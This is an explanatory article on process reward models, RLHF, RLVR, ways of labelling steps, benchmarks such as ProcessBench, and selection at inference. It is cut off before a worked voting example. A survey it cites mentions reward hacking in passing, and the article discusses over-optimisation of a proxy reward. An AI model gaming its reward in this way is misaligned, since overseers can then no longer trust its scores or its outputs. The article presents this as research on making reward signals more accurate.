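# Process rewards and inference-time alignment compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

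## What RLHF does, and the two changes proposed to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that its answers come closer to what people want. Initial training teaches the model to continue text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). That task does not distinguish a helpful continuation from an unhelpful one, or a sound proof from a plausible imitation. In RLHF, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers. An optimisation procedure then changes the first model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers score higher.

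Two families of methods differ from RLHF. Researchers proposed process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning, because a single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. They proposed inference-time methods, which use the score while the model is answering and leave its weights unchanged, to adapt a model without the expense of retraining it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

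*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and needed only 5,000 human comparisons to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

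About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers through ordinary supervised training. The result serves as a fixed reference model, and later training should not stray too far from it.

Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. Ranking answers is easier than scoring them, as Ziegler and colleagues had found that people could not give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores.

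A reward model then learned to turn those pairs into a number for any answer. It is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
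```

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r_A − r_B. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% of judges will choose A, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each response the judges chose. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

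These scores reflect disagreements among the people who compared the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. The next stage therefore optimises a proxy reward, a learned stand-in for quality.

In that last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

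### The objective and its exact solution

PPO is not told simply to raise the reward. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

```
average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π  −  β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The second term is a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit (nat) of divergence.

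The KL penalty is needed even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. When the reward is imperfect, the penalty also helps limit over-optimisation, in which the policy gains score while losing quality. This can happen when the policy moves far from the answers the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on similar answers.

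The penalised problem has an exact solution:

```
π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)
```

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then renormalises. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π_opt.

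Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The average reward is 0.5 under the reference model, 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5. Halving β also raises the divergence from 0.30 nats to 1.06, so the second gain of about half a point requires a much larger increase in divergence than the first. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. The reference model's coverage, meaning how much probability it already gives to good answers, limits everything that follows.

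The formula describes a distribution over answers, which can be sampled with or without changing the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the policy behave like π_opt. The alternative is to leave the reference model as it is, draw many answers from it, and pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that, if the reward is bounded, this procedure converges to the RLHF optimum for the same β as the number of samples grows.

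Training and inference-time methods need not come equally close to the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier as a known reward, so that they could estimate the optimum by reweighting samples and compare their trained policies with it. After two million training samples, PPO still fell well short of the optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. At larger divergences, where good answers are rare under the reference model, they could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum by reweighting, while the trained policies continued to gain reward. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. A faulty reward model gives both methods the wrong target, so switching from training to inference does not fix the problem.

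The constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a lot of computation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that Z(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Its method, DPO, uses this to train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO has the same objective as RLHF and can be grouped with it for most purposes.

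### What is scored, where the score comes from, and when it is used

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating three separate choices as one. A method can score a whole answer or a single step, and calling it "process-based" means only that it scores steps. The score can come from human preferences, a correctness check, or another model's judgement. It can be used in training or at inference.

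An algebra problem helps to keep them apart. It is adapted from one that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave to their labellers. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator, minus 7. What is the numerator? Suppose a model writes:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
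4. Therefore x = 7.
5. The numerator is 7.

Step 3 should read 6x − 14, and the right answer is 14.

Under RLHF, a person compares this whole solution with another, and the reward model learns to give each a single score. The score reflects what the labellers tended to like, which may be correct algebra, tidy layout or both.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the labeller with a program. The program extracts the 7, compares it with the stored answer, 14, and returns a reward of zero. All five steps receive that zero, including the two correct ones. If the model had made a second mistake in step 4 and written x = 14, the program would have returned the full reward.

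An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole answer. For mathematics, it typically learns from solutions marked right or wrong, then estimates, without the answer key, how likely a new solution is to be right. Sources define the term differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts RLHF's preference model as an ORM because it also scores complete answers, while Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, keeps the name for models that learn from right-or-wrong labels. Many ORMs also output a number after every step or even every token, but the training label at each position is whether the final answer is right, not whether that step is. In the example, an ORM would learn "incorrect" for steps 1 and 2 as well.

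A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. On this solution, a good one might return 0.98, 0.97 and then 0.05, which puts the mistake at step 3. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the two kinds of reward model. Labelling steps 4 and 5 requires a convention for what counts as "correct", because step 4 follows logically from step 3, which is wrong. Uesato and colleagues label a step correct only if everything so far is right, so both steps count as wrong. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first mistake. Both groups also had a safety motive, since people can inspect steps they have learned to judge.

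Best-of-N can use scores from any of the reward models above. The model writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) already describes it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that doesn't require training the policy. If another sample expands the bracket correctly and scores higher, the solution ending in 7 is discarded, but the model remains as prone to the slip as before.

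| Method | What is scored | Where the score comes from | When it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Whole answer | Human preferences, through a reward model | Training |
| RLVR | Whole answer | Automatic check of the result | Training |
| Best-of-N with an ORM | Whole answer | Model trained on right-or-wrong labels | Inference |
| Best-of-N with a PRM | Each step, then combined | Model trained on step labels | Inference |
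| Reinforcement learning with a PRM | Each step | Model trained on step labels | Training |

The table does not list every combination. PRMs appear in it twice because researchers use them both to search among answers and to train policies, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents. A step score can also come from a program instead of a learned judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program checks each step against a declared specification of the inputs and outputs allowed for that kind of step. Step scores can also be derived from outcome checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes sampling several continuations from a given step and scoring the step by the fraction that reach the known answer. In the example above, most continuations from the end of step 2 would presumably reach 14, but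 few from the end of step 3 would.

### Two rivals under one name

RLHF was the standard way to train a model against a score when Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues wrote, but it no longer is for reasoning tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and replaced only the reward model, using a check that gives 10 points for a correct result and 0 otherwise. According to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), rule-based outcome rewards then attracted wide attention with the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek chose them because they resist reward hacking and lower training costs. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) adds that they reduce the need for human preference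 data.

However, a check needs something to check against, and there is no stored answer for whether a reply to a distressed user was kind or whether a borderline request deserved a refusal. Tülu 3's pipeline reflects this limit. Its developers first tuned the model on preferences with DPO, then ran RLVR on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following. In the 8-billion-weight version, RLVR raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That is a small drop in one model, but it shows that safety scores can fall while mathematics scores rise.

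"Better than RLHF" can therefore mean two things. On reasoning tasks, the relevant baseline is now RLVR, and a step-reward method that outscores a preference-trained model on mathematics has beaten a baseline that few developers still use there. On helpfulness and safety, the relevant baseline is RLHF itself, including DPO, and beating RLVR on mathematics doesn't show that a method would beat RLHF on these goals.

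## Getting step labels and training a step scorer

An answer key is enough to train an outcome reward model, but a process reward model (PRM) needs a label for each step, which an answer key doesn't provide. Developers have to decide where each step begins and ends, get the steps labelled, choose a model to train on the labels, and combine its step scores into one score, and each of these decisions changes what the PRM measures.

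### What counts as a step

Most projects split a solution into steps at each line break. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put one step on each line. The Qwen team at Alibaba split at blank lines instead (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*).

Line breaks don't reliably separate reasoning steps, because some models put several within a single calculation while others write a whole argument as one paragraph. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found both problems in *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding. They removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones so that each step was a logically complete part of the argument.

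Projects also differ on what makes a step wrong. ProcessBench counts bad arithmetic, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. Lightman and colleagues had raters label a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, neutral if it was sound but got no closer to the solution, and positive if it was sound and made progress.

Most projects stop labeling after the first error because "correct" is ambiguous for steps that build on a mistake, as in the algebra example. Lightman and colleagues give two further reasons. A rater judging a solution without an answer key must find its first mistake anyway, so recording where the mistake is takes little extra work. Stopping there also keeps the comparison with outcome labels fair, because the step labels then add only the location of that mistake.

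Some papers also label the steps after the first mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, as a strict competition marker would. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each step only against what comes before it, so step 4 of the algebra example, which draws x = 7 from the faulty line before it, would pass.

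### Human raters

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. One model built on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

Raters first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The researchers slipped more test questions into each later round and removed raters whose work got worse. Raters saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution; seeing one might have biased them towards one route.

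In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, raters judged several alternative next steps and could write their own when all were bad. This often led to long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. The researchers then had raters label complete solutions instead, stopping at the first negative step.

They also chose which solutions to show raters. Labeling a solution with an obvious blunder does little to improve a PRM, so in each of ten rounds they used the current PRM to rank a batch of solutions and gave raters the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these.

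Lightman and colleagues estimate from a simulation that this kind of selection makes labelling 2.6 times more data-efficient. In the simulation, their large PRM replaced human raters and labelled the solutions used to train much smaller models. Four-fifths of each training set were the most convincing wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. When they also retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had when collecting PRM800K, training became unstable and the results were no better. The estimate therefore supports selecting convincing wrong answers, but not retraining the selecting model as well.

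Expert labels are slow to produce and not always consistent. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and could see the reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and if they disagreed, more were added, up to a total of five, until three agreed. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached three-way agreement. Among the remaining flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators agreed on only about half. Labeling Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours of work, including reviews, or at least 16 minutes a step.

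### Rollouts: letting the answer key label the steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without raters by changing the definition. For them a good step is one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A "completer" model samples several continuations from the step, called rollouts, and their results give two possible labels:

```
hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, otherwise 0
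soft label = rollouts that reach the right answer / all rollouts
```

Suppose the completer makes eight attempts from the end of each step in the earlier five-step algebra solution, which has a mistake in step 3.

| Solution up to | Rollouts reaching 14 | Soft label | Hard label | Correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| Step 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | Yes |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No |
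| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Step 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

One rollout reached 14 from the faulty line, perhaps by going back to the equation in step 2 or by making a second error that cancelled the first. Because of this lucky completion, the hard label marks step 3 as correct, and the first labeled error moves to step 4. A PRM that rightly gives step 3 a 5% chance of being correct then has a training loss of 3.0 on that step, compared with 0.05 under the true label.

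The soft label does better on this step. It falls from 0.625 to 0.125 at the error, and the same PRM incurs a loss of only 0.42. But the soft label for step 2 is only 0.625 even though that step is correct, and a stronger completer would give the same step a higher label.

More rollouts make a hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct, because a single success is enough. If a completion from a wrong step succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With their largest completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels.

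Hard problems produce the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a good step, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step gets a score of zero.

In the table, requiring at least two successes would put the error in the right place. But when Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, every increase made the resulting PRM worse. They don't isolate the cause, but a higher threshold also rejects more good steps on hard problems.

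The evidence on whether hard or soft labels work better is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference and trained on hard labels for convenience. *From Static to Dynamic*, a 2025 paper on adaptive rollouts, uses the soft estimates directly as targets, on the grounds that uncertain estimates near 0.5 then influence the model less. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on three million training examples and also found little difference at first, but hard labels were clearly better once they had filtered out the noisiest labels. Their comparison is the most direct of the three, and it suggests that noise had hidden the difference.

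Rollouts also take a lot of compute, since even the five-step example needs 40. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number with OmegaPRM. This method takes a solution with a wrong answer and runs rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. The method then repeats the test on the suspected half. With k rollouts per test and M steps, the number of rollouts grows as k log M instead of kM.

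In the example, the search would test step 3, find one success, test step 4, find none, and stop. It would use 16 rollouts instead of 40 and reach the same wrong conclusion. A lucky completion may even do more harm here, because the search never rechecks the half it has cleared.

OmegaPRM keeps its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours rollouts that continue from a point where most attempts succeed but end in a wrong answer, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing mistakes. The method produced over 1.5 million step labels. *SCAN* (2025) also starts from rollout labels but treats them as noisy data to be cleaned. It identifies noise and the amount of computing required as the two main problems with labelling steps this way.

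### Model judges and consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues have a more basic objection to rollouts. A rollout estimates whether the solution will succeed from a given step, but a PRM is supposed to measure whether the step itself is correct, so more accurate rollout estimates don't solve the problem.

They tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. The judge was a larger Qwen model prompted to check every step. The last column is an F1 score out of 100 for finding the first error in each ProcessBench solution.

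| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human raters, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on PRM800K, the smallest set, performed best. It led even on Olympiad-level problems, which are harder than the MATH problems that make up PRM800K. Wang and colleagues had reported that their rollout labels worked better than PRM800K, but they measured how often a PRM picks a solution with the right final answer. On that measure, the Qwen rollouts also do better than the human labels.

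A judge and a set of rollouts tend to fail for different reasons, since plausible prose can mislead a judge and rollouts can mislabel a step by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only when both methods placed the first error at the same step. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In the algebra example, the rollouts point to step 4 and a competent judge would point to step 3, so the filter would discard the solution.

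The team's released PRMs, trained on the filtered labels, score 73.5 (7 billion weights) and 78.3 (72 billion), well above the human-label result in the table. Filtering requires both the rollouts and the judge, so producing the labels still takes considerable compute. Kamoi and colleagues add that training on labels from a stronger model only transfers abilities that model already has.

### Formal checkers

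Where a step has a precise logical form, a program can check it. Kamoi and colleagues use Z3, an automated solver for logical formulas, and Isabelle, a proof checker. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and a model writes two steps:

1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

Z3 tests a step by checking whether the step's cited premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. Step 1 is valid because this is impossible. Step 2 is invalid because it can happen when B is true and C is false. C does follow from the full set of premises, but the model cited the wrong one, an error that a checker looking only at the conclusion would have missed.

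The resulting training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong by design. The labels are accurate and need no human raters or rollouts. But the method is hard to apply widely because the model has to write its solution in a formal language. Kamoi and colleagues used only logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics to keep checking simple.

What such a PRM learns seems to carry over to ordinary prose. Kamoi and colleagues used ProcessBench's steps to measure the probability that a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Training on the formal data raised this probability from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5.

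Compilers for proof languages can also provide step labels. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) trains a verifier on feedback from the compiler of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Steps before the first compilation error count as correct, while a comparison model trained on outcomes gets one label for the entire text.

### Labels from outcomes alone, and from a model's routing

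Two methods from 2026 need no raters, rollouts or separate judge to assess the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, TIPS. A language model reads a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step, and then states whether the whole solution is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-reward responses in each batch more likely, including their step labels, which nobody has checked.

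The idea is that careful checking of steps leads to better verdicts, so rewarding verdicts also rewards careful checking. Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about the true step labels, measured in bits:

```
information about steps  ≥  uncertainty about the outcome before thinking
                            − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts
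                            − uncertainty about the outcome once the steps are known
```

Each term corresponds to a way the method can fail. If the model can guess the outcome at a glance, it doesn't need to check the steps. If its verdicts stay poor, the second term makes the bound too weak to be useful. The third term matters when good steps don't guarantee a correct outcome or bad steps don't prevent one. The bound applies to the written thoughts, so it doesn't guarantee that the step labels printed after them are accurate.

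Fan and colleagues expect the third term to be small in mathematics, but ProcessBench gives some reason to doubt this. In its hardest subset, Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 solutions with a flawed step still end in the right answer. TIPS nevertheless scores 80.0 on that subset, which is better than the theory would suggest.

With 3,200 outcome-labeled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The gains were smaller for agents, which act through tools over many turns. The same model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and a larger Qwen model got worse on one of the four tasks.

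Outcome-based shortcuts do not always work this well. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic guesses at the missing step labels. The paper concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its step labels from inside a model. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router gives every expert a probability, and the sum for the chosen experts measures how concentrated the routing is. Deng and colleagues compute three quantities for each step: the average of this sum over the step (M), its average over the step's opening tokens (H), and how much it varies within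 the step (D). They rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 within the solution, then label the step M + H − D. A separate model, RoCo-PRM, learns to predict this label from the text.

The labels take almost no extra computation, since the router computes these probabilities anyway. In tests where a PRM picks the weakest step and another model rewrites the solution from there, RoCo-PRM beat or tied the other PRMs in all 30 settings, with average gains of about 1.5 points over the strongest alternative.

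Deng and colleagues chose the formula by comparing routing with the scores of existing PRMs, so it may reproduce those PRMs' mistakes. Because of the rescaling, even a flawless solution has a lowest-scoring step, so the label can suggest where to look first for an error but isn't designed to show whether there is one.

### Three kinds of scorer

The survey by Zheng and colleagues sorts PRMs mainly into discriminative, generative and implicit ones.

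A discriminative PRM reads the problem and the solution so far and outputs a number r between 0 and 1. For a step with label y, the usual training loss is

```
loss = −[ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ]
```

With hard labels, only one of the two terms in the loss is nonzero. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when r equals the label. Lightman and colleagues had their model predict a single label token after each step, so one pass over a solution scores every step. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a small network that produces a number. Another option is to train on pairs of alternative steps with the Bradley-Terry loss that RLHF uses for whole answers.

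A generative verifier writes a critique of the step, then answers yes or no. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model's raw output values for the two words are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88. Writing the critique takes more computation than producing only a number, but it lets the model redo a calculation, and people can read the critique. Most such verifiers learn from critiques written by a stronger model, although TIPS does not.

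An implicit PRM is trained on outcomes, without step labels. It uses the same link between rewards and probabilities as DPO. If training turns a reference model π_ref into a model π, the reward for an answer is, up to a constant, β · log(π / π_ref). The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so this reward can be split into a reward for each step. If the trained model gives a step a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.08, the step's reward is β · log(0.25), or about −1.39β. The step rewards add up to the answer's reward, but training on outcomes doesn't ensure that a faulty step gets a low one.

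Fan and colleagues compared the last two kinds using the same 4-billion-weight Qwen model and the same 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions. The implicit PRM scored 26.7 on ProcessBench and TIPS scored 77.7. Even when trained on 197,000 solutions, the implicit PRM reached only 41.5. Neither was trained on step labels, so in this setting the written reasoning mattered far more than the amount of data.

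### From step scores to a solution score

To compare two solutions with a PRM, the user has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. The most common rules take the product or the minimum of the scores, and the two rules can rank the solutions differently.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

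The product ranks B higher, and the minimum ranks A higher. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right, so B is more likely to be correct. But the product also falls as steps are added. If someone split each of A's steps into two and the PRM gave every half 0.95, the product would drop to 0.36 even though the mathematics was the same. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of steps, or on how many of them are doubtful.

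The choice may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues tried each rule with the scorer trained on PRM800K, counting neutral steps either as good or as bad. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems.

Neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores makes sense for a PRM trained on rollouts, because each score estimates the chance of eventual success and so already accounts for the steps still to come. Suppose one solution has scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and another has 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The products are 0.32 and 0.44, so the second ranks higher, although the first is far more likely to be right by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works best for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product and the minimum suit those trained on human or judge labels. A PRM used only for its last score works as an outcome reward model.

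Some PRMs do this even under the minimum rule. Zhang and colleagues found four PRMs that gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

### Testing whether a scorer finds the error

Picking good answers is weak evidence that a PRM can judge individual steps, so researchers have built tests that measure how well it locates errors. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote for problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the scorer must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none.

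The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a scorer that accepts every solution gets a low F1. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 49.5.

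The table gives results from Fan and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Here, a "judge" is a general model that follows a prompt and has had no PRM training.

| Scorer | Source of step supervision | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, as judge | None | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion weights | Outcomes only | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, as judge | None | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, as judge | None | 79.3 |
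| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a judge | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| SCAN, retrained on a 4-billion-weight model | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human raters | 56.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Outcomes and a stronger model | 46.6 |

The order of these scores doesn't rank the label sources, because the underlying models differ in size and age. The 4-billion-parameter model behind TIPS scores 60.3 as a judge before any further training, already more than the PRM trained on human labels. Scores also depend on the evaluation settings. EurusPRM-Stage2 scores 46.6 here but 31.3 in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation on the same benchmark, so small gaps between papers mean little.

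PRMBench is larger, with over 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels. Its 2025 paper, *PRMBench*, groups the tests under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. According to Pandit and colleagues, its builders took correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model insert mistakes, which may not resemble the mistakes models make unprompted. Because PRMBench reuses PRM800K solutions, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves every model trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison.

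Hard2Verify is much harder than either. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short answer to check. The graders marked 42% of the steps as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error on Hard2Verify. The best of the 29 verifiers, all from 2025 or earlier, was GPT-5, which scored 69.7 and had written some of the solutions it graded.

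Pandit and colleagues traced the weak results to verifiers that mark nearly every step correct. A PRM that works on textbook exercises may therefore help little with proofs, where there is no answer key and step checking would be most valuable.

### A bias towards approval

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) finds the same leniency on PRMBench and calls it overcredit bias. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones.

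They attribute much of this to the training data. A wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first bad one. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, although only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer. Under the usual loss, a model therefore does best on uncertain steps by leaning towards "correct".

That can't be the full explanation, because Qwen's PRM was trained on labels from rollouts and a judge, not on PRM800K. A plausible second source of leniency is the rule that a step counts as correct if just one of eight rollouts succeeds, since a wrong step is then labeled correct whenever a completion succeeds by luck. Not all PRMs share the bias. GenPRM-7B, a generative verifier in the same comparison, caught 74% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52% of the correct ones.

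Agrawal and colleagues argue that false approvals do more harm than false alarms. Suppose a verifier simply accepts or rejects whole answers, and the user takes one of the accepted ones. Let p be the share of answers that are right and α the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If it accepts all the right ones, then with many samples the chance of getting a right answer approaches

```
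p / (p + (1 − p) · α)
```

With p = 0.3, the limit is 38% when α = 0.69 and 48% when α = 0.47, and more sampling won't raise it. A verifier whose only error was rejecting some good answers would have no such limit, since the user could keep sampling until it accepted one. Real PRMs give graded scores, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

PRISM trains the model on pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same beginning. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the surplus of positive labels no longer matters. PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. PRISM also uses later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps, because they come too early. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels. Training starts with easy pairs and moves to harder ones.

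On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that get approval from 69.3% to 47.1%. Some of that gain may arise because PRISM's training pairs and PRMBench's problems both come from PRM800K, though Agrawal and colleagues also report fewer false approvals on ProcessBench. A step borrowed from later in a solution can be true and even derivable at the earlier point, so a PRM trained to reject it might also mark down a solver who sensibly skips a line.

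## Using step scores to choose and search among solutions

At inference, a PRM can score finished solutions, or score each step as the model writes it so that weak attempts stop early.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Reranking, which is best-of-N with a reward model, returns the solution with the highest score. The main alternative, majority voting, samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no reward model. Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

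Suppose a model writes six solutions to the earlier algebra problem, whose answer is 14.

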